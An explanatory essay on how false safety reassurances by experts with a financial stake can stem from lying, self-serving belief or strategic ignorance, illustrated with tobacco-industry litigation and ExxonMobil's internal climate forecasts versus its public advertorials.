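# Lying and sincere self-serving belief among experts with a financial stake

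## How a false reassurance can be a lie, a bias or a refusal to look

People who make or sell a product usually know more about its dangers than their customers do, and they stand to lose money if those dangers become widely known. When they wrongly tell the public that the product is safe, they are often lying. But some come to believe the claim because it serves their financial interest, and others deliberately avoid finding out whether it is true. Historians, courts and psychologists have argued over which of these happened with cigarettes, fossil fuels, opioid painkillers and a fraudulent blood-testing company, and the same argument has begun about the companies that build artificial intelligence. The answer matters because the threat of a fraud suit may deter a liar but does little to deter someone who thinks she is telling the truth.

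In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, head of research and development at Philip Morris, wrote a confidential document that, according to SourceWatch's *Carcinogens in cigarettes, 1961*, listed about 42 known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. A cigarette executive who had read that list and then told smokers they had nothing to worry about would have had good reason to think his reassurance false.

The typical Canadian financial adviser who steers clients into expensive mutual funds seems to believe his own poor advice, even though he earns commissions on the funds. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined how a large sample of such advisers invested their own savings, and found that they bought the same kind of costly funds for themselves. Their risk-adjusted returns after fees were around −3% a year, about as bad as their clients' returns.

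### Lying, and misleading without lying

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. Under the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this the traditional definition.

Under this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who reports in good faith that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied, even if there are none. A speaker can also lie while saying something true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he has sent them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. The addressee can be a general audience, so a television commercial can be a lie,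 even if nobody believes it. Keeping quiet is not lying, because a lie requires a statement.

The definition of lying also leaves out much deliberate deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she was out with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, and they disagree about whether it is a kind of lie. The disagreement hardly matters to a customer deciding what to smoke or swallow. A company does what Mary did if it answers a question about cancer by saying, correctly, that no court has ever found against it. The term *strategic misrepresentation* covers both saying what one does not believe and misleading on purpose, when done for gain.

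### Believing what it pays to believe

A *sincere motivated belief* is one that a person really holds, but formed or kept partly because it serves her interest. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave an influential account of the process behind such beliefs. People who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and the bias enters when they search their memories for facts and rules that would help. A student who wants to think he will do well recalls his successes more readily than his failures, finds the case convincing, and does not notice that he could also have built the opposite case. If he cannot build a respectable argument, he gives the conclusion up. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) likewise argues that people do not simply believe what they want to believe, but have to reason their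 way there.

That limit may be looser for experts than it sounds. A toxicologist knows far more ways to find fault with an unwelcome study than a layman does. In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) cite experiments in which the people who scored highest on numeracy and reflective thinking were less prone than others to self-serving reasoning on neutral questions, but more prone to it on charged ones such as climate change and gun control. Being answerable to others sometimes helps. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments reasoned more carefully, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. An expert who first has to defend her view when a journalist calls has already read the files, so being answerable may come too late to make her more careful.

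Self-deception seems paradoxical because the same person must both know the truth and not know it. On the traditional definition it cannot be lying, because a lie must be told to someone else. Bénabou and Tirole avoid the paradox by separating the process into three dates. At the first, a person receives good or bad news. At the second, he acts on what he remembers of it. At the third, he faces the consequences. He deceives himself between the first and second dates by remembering bad news as good or ambiguous, or by forgetting it, which they call reality denial. This gives him comfort or the confidence to carry on at the second date, but he suffers from the resulting mistakes at the third. If he knows he has this habit, he can discount his optimism a little, but he still cannot recover the news he has forgotten or distorted.

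The model implies that people deceive themselves less when the resulting mistakes hurt them more. The person in the model bears the consequences of his own mistakes. When customers bear them instead, a comforting false belief does the expert little harm, so one would expect more self-deception.

*Strategic ignorance* comes earlier, before any signal arrives. People avoid information because it could distress or harm them or oblige them to act. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of people at risk of HIV or Huntington's disease, many of whom refuse a test even when it is free, accurate and anonymous, because they dread the result. A company may avoid testing a product because a bad result on file could force it to warn customers or withdraw the product. In the crudest cases, the legal doctrine of willful blindness treats deliberate avoidance of a suspected fact as knowledge of it.

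### Three gaps between the evidence and the public statement

Suppose a company's safety expert has to say how likely a new product is to cause serious harm within ten years. A study the company could easily commission would put the risk at 30%. The evidence already in the company's files supports 20%. The expert has read the files and privately believes the risk is 8%, but she says in public that it is 1%.

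| | Risk | Distance to the next line |
|---|---|---|
| What easily obtainable evidence would show | 30% | Ignorance gap: 10 points |
| What the evidence in hand supports | 20% | Bias gap: 12 points |
| What the expert privately believes | 8% | Deception gap: 7 points |
| What the expert says in public | 1% | |

The three gaps add up to 29 points, the difference between the figure the company could have known and the figure the public heard. An expert who believed 20% and said 1% would have a deception gap of 19 points and no bias gap. An expert who believed 1% and said so would have a bias gap of 19 points but would be honest. Both would make the same statement, so the size of the error doesn't show whether a reassurance was a lie. If the expert palters, the bottom row should contain the figure she wants her audience to believe, since her actual words may be true.

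These percentages are a shorthand for sorting cases, since nobody can measure a private belief exactly and a set of studies rarely yields a single figure. Real cases also mix lying, bias and refusal to look, particularly inside a large organisation. A chemist may believe the risk is 20%, a vice-president may believe it is 8%, and the press officer who writes "1%" may have no opinion. Under the traditional definition, that press officer is not lying, because she does not believe the statement is false. A financial stake can also push the figure up, as when someone who sells protection against a danger has a reason to say 40%.

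Bias is easier to allege unfairly than lying or a refusal to look. A belief that suits its holder can still be correct. Critics of the early research on motivated reasoning also pointed out that a self-serving conclusion may simply have looked more plausible to someone who started with different assumptions.

Even when an expert is plainly wrong, the financial stake may not be the cause. Bénabou and Tirole describe some signs that distinguish motivated thinking from ordinary mistakes. The most useful is the direction of the errors. Careless people should err both ways, while motivated people err towards whatever suits them, and may even switch from overrating themselves to underrating themselves when that becomes more useful. Another sign is anger at a contrary finding, which suggests that the person is protecting a belief, since someone who is merely confused has no reason to resent more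 data. Neither sign is conclusive in a single case, because an expert who has been wrong once, in the convenient direction, might have been unlucky.

### Trivers's theory of self-deception

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has argued since the 1980s that people move between lying and sincere belief, which would make the two harder to tell apart. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), he describes self-deception as the active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind, and suggests that people deceive themselves partly to deceive others better.

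A person who knows that his story is false may give himself away. He has to keep two versions of events in his head, which takes effort, and if he is caught, people will punish him more harshly than they would for a mistake. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) points out that someone who has first convinced himself escapes or reduces all of these problems and also appears more confident. To explain how one mind can deceive itself, the paper supposes that a person's conscious memories or attitudes can differ from his unconscious ones. The theory requires the conscious belief to be real rather than an act, as *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* (van der Weele and Schwardmann) stresses. Evidence for the theory was thin until experiments such as those in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) found that people privately became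 more overconfident once they could earn money by persuading others.

In the example, an expert who believes 20% but says 1% has a deception gap of 19 points. She gives the same reassuring talk for years, and it goes better on the days when she half believes it. Eventually she believes 8%. Neither the talk nor the files have changed, but 12 points have moved from the deception gap to the bias gap, and the change may not have happened on any particular day.

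She may also never fully believe her own reassurance. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive and the question of whether self-deceptive speech is credible. They note that observers often notice a gap between what self-deceivers say and what they truly believe, and that some of the self-deceivers' affirmations have a ritual quality, which they explain as partly signals to the speaker herself. This seems a fair description of an expert who has talked herself down to an estimate of 8% and still says 1%. The objection weakens the claim that self-deception makes people good deceivers more than the claim that lying and belief blend into each other. That blending doesn't depend on natural selection either. It would be enough for salespeople who believe their pitch to sell more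 and for employers to promote them.

If experts get a lighter penalty for a false reassurance they sincerely believed, those who lied also have a reason to claim they believed it, so the claim alone is weak evidence of sincerity.

### Clues to what a speaker believed

Better evidence comes from five places. The most direct is the comparison of private with public words. A memo that puts the risk at 8%, next to a press release that puts it at 1%, is as close as an outsider gets to seeing a deception gap. Documents are rarely this clear. When Wakeham's 1961 paper came out at a liability trial almost 27 years later, Philip Morris lawyers replied that nothing in it showed he believed that these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. Richard Kluger, who has written on the history of the industry, asks why, in that case, Wakeham was urging the company to start a major new research programme.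 That is a good question, but it relies more on what Wakeham wanted done than on what he wrote. Comparing private and public words also can't rule deception out, because a clean set of memos fits an honest expert, a self-deceived one and a careful liar equally well.

What people do with their own money is harder to fake. The Canadian advisers bought what they sold. Estate agents seem to behave differently. In the 2018 draft of their paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study in which agents left their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. The advisers probably weren't buying bad funds for show, since clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he showed it to them, and the average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios.

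A third clue is whether the statement changes with the audience. An expert who believes the figure is 8% can say so to customers, regulators, investors and the insurer. If the expert tells the insurer 8% and customers 1%, at least one of them isn't being told what the expert believes. Differences of emphasis are normal, so the comparison should only be made between answers to the same question.

A belief that an expert held before acquiring a financial stake cannot be a product of that stake, though the stake may still explain why the expert has the job. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise the possibility that firms with bad incentives hire advisers who will give expensive advice sincerely. They do not think this explains their own sample, in which the advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened. In a firm that did hire this way, each employee could be honest, and the firm's incentives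 would still have shaped the advice through its choice of whom to hire.

The last clue, which is easy to misread, is whether the expert keeps the belief after the financial stake ends. An expert who changes her mind the week after she sells her shares may have been lying, or she may have lost her reason for avoiding an honest look at the evidence. A sudden reversal suggests lying and a slow one suggests bias, but neither is conclusive. Keeping the belief is evidence against lying. The Canadian advisers went on chasing past returns and buying expensive funds after they left the industry, and their trading showed no systematic change from before they entered it to after they left. This is strong evidence that they were sincere, and some evidence that commissions had not biased their judgment and that many of them were simply wrong about investing.

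## Tobacco companies and what their documents show they knew

The Canadian advisers' own portfolios suggest that they believed their advice, whereas the American cigarette companies' internal papers mostly suggest that the companies did not believe what they told the public. Decades of lawsuits forced the companies to hand over internal documents, and millions of their memos and laboratory reports are now public. Relying largely on such papers, a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had knowingly deceived smokers for about fifty years. The evidence of knowing deception is strong, but it is much stronger for the 1970s than for 1954, and stronger for the companies than for most of the individuals who ran them.

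### The cancer studies and the Frank Statement

In 1950 several research teams, including Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, reported that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other people to have smoked heavily. These studies asked patients about their past habits, so a sceptic could still attribute the link to faulty memories or an unusual selection of patients. Later work was harder to dismiss on those grounds. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger produced cancers in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, and in 1954 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn published a study that had followed 187,766 men over time. *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact Annotations* (2003), which the U.S. Department of Justice prepared for its case against the industry, cites all of these studies. In November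 1953 a panel set up by the British health ministry concluded, in a report it did not publish, that the association was real and that there was a strong presumption that smoking was the cause.

In December 1953 the presidents of five American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, and they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the companies agreed from the beginning that none of them would advertise its own brand as less risky. In a memo, the firm ruled out claiming, for example, that a special filter made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what", which would have reminded smokers of cancer.

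On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They told readers that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and that they would pay for more research through a new joint committee. They continued to call the link between smoking and disease an "open question" for more than forty years.

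It is hard to say whether the advertisement was a lie in 1954. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, issued a report in 1964. So "not proven" was a defensible description of the science ten years earlier, and a company president who disliked the new studies could have found respectable reasons to doubt them. But Kessler also found that before 1964, people inside the companies acknowledged a link in internal documents while the companies jointly denied it in public. The companies hardly changed their public position as the evidence in their files grew, and it became harder to hold honestly.

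### Private words and public words

Scientists at R.J. Reynolds wrote that the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes was "now well established". Twenty-eight years later, the company still described the link between smoking and disease in its advertising as "an open controversy".

Helmut Wakeham's list of carcinogens at Philip Morris, in a memo dated 15 November 1961, came from a serious laboratory. Kluger recounts that Wakeham brought in Archer Martin, a Nobel laureate who had helped develop gas chromatography, to help train his staff to find the compounds in smoke. Wakeham also wrote in the memo that smoking seemed to promote tumours more strongly than it started them. This remark is hard to reconcile with company lawyers' later argument that he had been talking only about animal carcinogens, since smoking is something people do.

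The table lists his memo and five other documents alongside public statements on the same subjects. The Tobacco Institute was the industry's publicity and lobbying body, and BATCo was a British sister company of the American manufacturer Brown & Williamson. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quotes four of the documents, and SourceWatch reproduces part of the Panzer memo from Kessler's opinion.

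| Date and writer | Private wording | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris | At least traces of 42 carcinogens in smoke | Philip Morris's general counsel (date not given): nobody has found an ingredient in tobacco or smoke "that causes human disease" |
| 1963, general counsel of Brown & Williamson | "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug" | 1994: the company's chief executive tells Congress he believes nicotine is not addictive |
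| 1972, Fred Panzer, Tobacco Institute | "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" | 1954 to the 1990s: whether smoking causes disease is an open question |
| 1974, a Philip Morris scientist, to the company's president | "simply not an adequate explanation to say that smoking is a habit" | 1982: the Tobacco Institute likens smokers' attachment to "tennis, jogging, candy, rock music" |
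| 1978, BATCo memo on its own research | "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery" | 1970s onwards: manufacturers promote "light" brands as less harmful |
| 1980, a Philip Morris scientist, on a paper about secondhand smoke | "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging" | After a 1981 study linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute advertised that it contained a statistical error |

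Some of these rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote the memo 31 years before the chief executive testified, and the chief executive may never have seen it. The Philip Morris general counsel's denial might have been literally true, if he meant that nobody had yet traced a human illness to one particular ingredient. That would make it paltering, which still counts as strategic misrepresentation if he intended smokers to conclude that cigarettes were safe.

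Deception is easier to see when the same person received the information and then denied it. In a 1971 television interview, Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied that smoking was a hazard to pregnant women or their babies. Wakeham had told him otherwise two years earlier. The response to the 1981 study of secondhand smoke looks worse. While the Tobacco Institute was telling the public that the study contained a statistical error, the industry's consultants reported that the institute knew there was no error and that the study was correct. If the consultants were right, the institute was publicizing a flaw it knew did not exist, whereas motivated reasoners exaggerate real flaws in research they dislike.

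The best-known tobacco document is ambiguous. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", explaining that doubt was the best way to compete with what the public took to be fact. The executive added that people within the business recognised that a controversy existed, and that public doubt would give the company a chance to put across the real facts. Someone who sincerely thought the case against cigarettes unproven could have written this, although the first line sounds like a confession when quoted alone. Panzer's memo is better evidence, because he described a strategy of raising doubts about the charge while avoiding a flat denial that anyone could check. William Kloepfer, who ran the Tobacco Institute's public relations, warned its president that their basic position left them open to the charge, and perhaps to an official ruling, that they were selling cigarettes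 with "false or misleading statements". He may have been admitting the charge or only worrying about lawsuits, but he can hardly have thought the position candid.

### Nicotine, the 1994 hearing and the Brown & Williamson papers

The companies had a better excuse for denying that nicotine was addictive, because the meaning of "addiction" had changed. The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report concluded that nicotine was addictive until 1988. The companies argued in court that they had kept to the older, narrower definition. That definition does not explain what they said about quitting. Their own researchers had told them that smokers' bodies came to depend on nicotine, yet the Tobacco Institute announced in 1988 that nobody could show that giving up cigarettes felt worse than "giving up any desired habit". The definition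 also does little to explain why industry representatives testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor dependence.

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies each testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury, though many people remember the hearing as seven men lying in a row. A witness who says "I believe" commits perjury only if he does not believe it. The testimony on its own is weak evidence of lying, because men whose careers depended on cigarettes also had a strong motive to accept a narrow definition of addiction that excluded nicotine.

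Within weeks, thousands of pages of internal Brown & Williamson papers had reached journalists and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied them. The papers included the 1963 memo about selling an addictive drug and showed how closely lawyers had supervised the company's research. Brown & Williamson went to court to get them back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995. Lawsuits by American states then forced the whole industry to release far more, and the university's archive now holds over 14 million tobacco documents. In its own case, the U.S. Department of Justice cited Brown & Williamson papers that the House of Representatives had posted online alongside thousands of others from company files.

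### How Judge Kessler inferred an intent to defraud

The government sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law that Congress passed to fight organised crime. RICO applies to anyone who conducts an enterprise through a pattern of certain crimes, including fraud by mail or wire. The government argued that the manufacturers and their joint bodies had formed such an enterprise in 1953 and used it ever since to defraud smokers.

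Kessler heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial, with 84 witnesses testifying in person and almost 14,000 exhibits. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke caused disease. She found that they had also falsely denied that nicotine was addictive and that they controlled its delivery to keep smokers addicted. They had passed off light cigarettes as less dangerous, falsely denied marketing to young people, and suppressed research and documents. She found that the government had failed to prove one serious allegation, that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

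Mail and wire fraud require a specific intent to defraud, not just a false statement. A company can have that intent only through particular people, so judges must look at the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved the statement, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained. Kessler had direct evidence of intent for a few of them, such as Cullman, but for most she inferred it. Typically, company research had established a fact, for instance that smoking was addictive, internal memos treated it as settled, and a senior executive whose job required him to know the company's research and strategy then told the public the opposite. A judge may infer that he knew he was misleading people, even if nobody can show that any particular memo reached him. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that people of such rank did not know.

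The testimony of William Farone, who worked as a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, strengthens the inference. He said he never met a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they asked how the company should respond and did not dispute it. Philip Morris had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an implicit admission that its existing cigarettes were making people ill. His testimony is unusually useful because it covers what executives said in conversation, which few memos record.

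In *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the companies objected that Kessler had relied on their "collective knowledge". If a chemist knows that a claim is false and a press officer who doesn't know this publishes it, neither intends to deceive, and combining what they know does not establish that intent. The appeals judges also doubted that intent could be collective, but they upheld the ruling because Kessler had reached the same result properly, by considering individual executives. They added that knowledge was so widespread in the companies that the executives had shown at least a reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for fraud.

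### The defence that executives believed what they said

The companies defended their statements on secondhand smoke as good-faith opinions in an unsettled debate. They pointed out that, by Kessler's own account, there was no consensus on it until the Surgeon General's report of 1986, and that some scientists had dissented even after that. Their argument that the question was open was strongest here, because the science was less settled than it was for smoking itself.

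Kessler rejected it because of what the companies knew from their own work. She found that their research had revealed the hazards of secondhand smoke since the 1970s. In 1982 a laboratory sponsored by Philip Morris concluded that the smoke drifting off a cigarette was more irritating or toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. She also found that the companies had hidden their role in public statements about secondhand smoke and had set up a research centre to make their studies look independent. On appeal the companies did not dispute these findings. They argued that the facts had been public and had not yet produced a consensus. The appeals judges answered that fraud depended on what the speaker knew, regardless of what other people thought at the time.

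The companies also argued that their denials could not have mattered to any reasonable customer, because everybody already knew that smoking was dangerous. Lawyers may argue both this and that the companies sincerely considered the question open, even if the two arguments conflict. But it would be odd if the public knew the answer while the people with the most research on the subject did not.

Kessler's reasoning deals better with executives who claimed not to know the evidence than with executives who knew it and had persuaded themselves it was wrong. An executive can know that his scientists think cigarettes cause cancer and still tell himself that scientists exaggerate. Trivers's theory predicts that some of the people paid to give reassuring speeches would come to believe them. In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris testified that cigarettes, if they were habit-forming at all,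 were much more like Gummi Bears, which he ate and disliked going without. He might have been lying, repeating a line his lawyers liked, or saying something he had convinced himself of. Because the court found recklessness, it could hold the companies liable without deciding whether such statements were sincere.

Sincere belief is a poor general explanation, though, for how the companies sold light cigarettes. Smokers who switch to them take more puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes, and so take in more tar than the label suggests. The companies studied this behaviour, which they called compensation, and worked out how to use it to make light brands appealing to addicted smokers while still advertising them as low in tar. Their engineers could not have done that if they believed compensation did not happen. Individual executives may have deceived themselves, but the companies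 designed products around compensation and concealed it from their customers. Farone testified that his supervisors tried to prevent any public acknowledgement of it.

### What the archive leaves out

Lawyers chose the best-known tobacco documents. The government searched millions of pages for sentences that would help it win its case, and journalists and historians have mainly quoted the most damaging ones. Any company that kept its letters for fifty years would have some embarrassing ones. A memo may also reflect its writer's ambitions. For example, Wakeham wanted money for research, so he had a reason to make the problem sound serious.

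The companies had the same files, however, and every reason to search them for evidence of honest doubt. If their executives had spent the 1970s privately arguing that the epidemiology was wrong, their lawyers would have shown those letters to the judge. Letting both sides select documents is a reasonable safeguard against quotation out of context, but it is weaker when documents have been destroyed. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Kessler's finding that various defendants had concealed research and destroyed documents, partly to protect themselves in litigation. The destruction continued during her own case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven senior Philip Morris executives broke her order to preserve documents. She barred all eleven from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million. Some of the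 lost material may have been harmless, but defendants with good lawyers seldom destroy documents that would help their case.

Judging individual executives more fairly would require documents that nobody had selected for their effect, such as everything one executive wrote in an ordinary year. Even those would leave out his unrecorded conversations and private thoughts.

### Why the penalties were small and the corrections late

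The government wanted the companies to give up $280 billion in past profits. JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006) reports that an appeals court ruled this out while the case was in progress. The part of RICO the government was using allows a judge only to "prevent and restrain" future violations, and taking away past profits does neither. Kessler refused for the same reason to make the companies pay for a national programme to help smokers quit. The appeals court agreed in 2009 that selling cigarettes to someone an earlier fraud had helped addict was an effect of that fraud, not a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports Kessler's complaint that the court's first ruling had limited the remedies she could order.

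She could still order the companies to stop making false statements, to drop words such as "light" and "low tar", and to give the public access to the documents they had disclosed in litigation. She also ordered them to publish corrective statements. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that these were to run on prime-time television at least once a week for a year and as full-page advertisements in 35 newspapers. The order was due to take effect in January 2007.

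The companies appealed, and then fought over the wording of the statements. Public Citizen's *Major Ruling in Federal Tobacco Litigation* describes Kessler's order settling the text, which covered five topics, 13 years into the suit. The statements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after she first ordered them, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Signs in shops followed in 2023.

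Kessler's 2012 version of the text began by telling readers that the companies had deliberately deceived the American public. An appeals court struck this out in 2015 because it concerned past conduct. Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies* reproduces the opening, which stated only that a federal court "has ordered" the companies to make the statement. The advertisements still told readers that smoking was deadly and addictive, but no longer that a court had found the companies' earlier denials to be deliberate.

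## ExxonMobil's climate forecasts and its public doubt

ExxonMobil is accused of deliberately deceiving the public about climate change, much as Judge Kessler found that the cigarette makers had done about smoking. No American court has made such a finding against an oil company. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company used its chief executives' statements and newspaper advertisements to question whether people were warming the planet at all. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, and the early forecasts were Exxon's.) There is very good evidence that the public statements contradicted the scientists' work, but it is harder to show that the people who made those statements disbelieved them.

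### How accurate the forecasts were

To find out what the company knew, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for projections of temperature over time that also gave the greenhouse gas levels behind them (*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers published between 1985 and 2003. Some differed only in how much carbon dioxide they assumed. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with outside academics, and took the other four from other researchers.

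The authors compared each projection with measured temperatures from the year it appeared until 2019, or until it ended. Their first test was simply how much warming it predicted per decade. A forecaster can fail that test by misjudging how much coal and oil people will burn, even if he understands the climate perfectly. The second test therefore used radiative forcing, which is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases cause:

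implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air increases forcing by about 3.7 watts per square metre. When a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the authors estimated the change in forcing as 5.35 × ln(later level ÷ earlier level).

A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the measurements included zero. On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections passed (63%). Counting each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained, gave 10 of 12 (83%). On the second test, 75% passed by either count. Of the six projections that failed the first test, four had predicted too little warming and two too much, so the company's scientists did not habitually overpredict warming.

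Wide error bars make it easier to pass such a test. The paper also gives each projection a skill score, which compares its typical error with that of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-change forecast scores zero. A score of 67% means the projection's error is about a third as large as the no-change forecast's. For comparison, the paper uses 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007, which Zeke Hausfather and colleagues had assessed in 2020.

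| | ExxonMobil's 16 projections | 18 academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C ± 0.04 | 0.19°C ± 0.03 |
| Average skill score, first test | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill score, second test | 67% | 69% |

Two of the 18 were also among ExxonMobil's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference. The models that company scientists ran themselves did slightly better than the company's average, scoring 72% and 75% on the two tests. One projection from 1985 scored 99% on the first test. The earliest, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored −22%, worse than a forecast of no change.

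An accurate forecast can be a lucky guess, so what an executive could reasonably have believed in 1982 depends on how firm the forecasts looked at the time. The study found that the scientists' projections carried an uncertainty of about ±21%, close to the ±16% of independent researchers, and ruled out the possibility that people would cause no warming. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 also estimated when the human effect would stand out from natural variation, and the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years.

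That date partly helps the company's case. In 1988 an executive could honestly have told the public that nobody had yet detected man-made warming, because his own scientists did not expect anyone to have done so by then. He could no longer honestly say this in 2004, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had announced in 1995 that it could detect a human influence. ExxonMobil nevertheless stated in 2004 that scientific uncertainties still limited its ability to judge the human role in recent climate change.

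### What newspaper readers learned

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what the company wrote for different audiences. They gathered 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written in the style of an editorial. Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran the advertorials in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

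They coded each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people. They treated doubt about whether warming was happening as reasonable up to 1990, when the IPCC concluded that it was, and doubt about its cause as reasonable up to 1995, when the IPCC concluded that people were contributing to it. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

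One of the two authors coded everything, which leaves room for bias. As a check, both coded the same 36 documents separately and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them. Disagreements of that size could move the figures by a few points but could hardly explain the gap between 80% and 12%. The different dates of the documents do not explain the gap either, since it also appeared when the authors compared only years that the categories shared.

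The advertorials also did not mention stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that a company could never sell if governments limited emissions. Twenty-four of the other documents discussed this risk, so an investor who read only the advertorials would not have known that the company had considered it.

### Whose belief counts

The forecasts give a fair idea of what the evidence in ExxonMobil's files supported, and the advertorials show what the company told the public. The difference between them is the sum of the bias gap and the deception gap. Measuring each gap separately requires knowing what the speakers privately believed, and the speakers were not the scientists who made the forecasts. A company can therefore contradict its own research without anyone lying, as the tobacco companies argued in their appeal.

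Several documents connect the forecasts to Exxon's senior managers. In July 1977 the scientist James Black briefed the corporation's Management Committee and showed it a graph in which man-made warming would make the Earth hotter than at any time in the previous 150,000 years. In 1982 Exxon's research arm prepared a briefing on the greenhouse effect, marked it proprietary, and circulated it widely to management. Its temperature forecast turned out to be quite accurate, and a manager showed a graph of it at an internal conference in 1984. A 1988 memo set out the company's public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

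The connection to the men who later spoke for the company is weaker. Lee Raymond became Exxon's chief executive in 1993, sixteen years after Black's briefing, and Rex Tillerson succeeded him in 2006. The argument about them has to resemble the one Kessler used against tobacco executives, which reasonably inferred that people of such rank must have known what their own researchers had established. By then they could also have learned the mainstream view from any IPCC report. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond said that many other scientists disagreed with that view, so he was evidently aware of it, but this does not show that he accepted it.

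### The case that executives sincerely discounted their own scientists

Raymond and Tillerson may have believed what they said. In 1999 Raymond dismissed climate projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation, and in 2015 Tillerson said that the models "simply are not that good". Many engineers distrust a simulation until it has been checked against measurements, and in the 1980s nobody could yet check these. The company's own scientists were cautious too. An internal paper from 1982, quoted by Supran and Oreskes, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, but noted that there was as yet no unambiguous evidence of warming. An executive who read that paper early in his career, and had every reason to hope the problem would go away, could have kept repeating its caveats for twenty years after they stopped being true. Kunda's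 account of motivated reasoning predicts this, because he could build a respectable argument from real uncertainties, and contrarian scientists outside the company were offering him more.

Some private papers support this reading. One internal document from 2002 refers to the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty, which is much like the company's public line. Later internal messages, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, also support it. Center for Climate Integrity's *New evidence of Exxon's lies will boost accountability efforts* (2023) treats them as proof of lying, because Tillerson and others went on undermining climate science for years after the company had publicly accepted climate change. If those messages expressed real doubts, however, they make the executives' earlier public doubts look more sincere, and the executives did not fully mean their later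 public acceptance.

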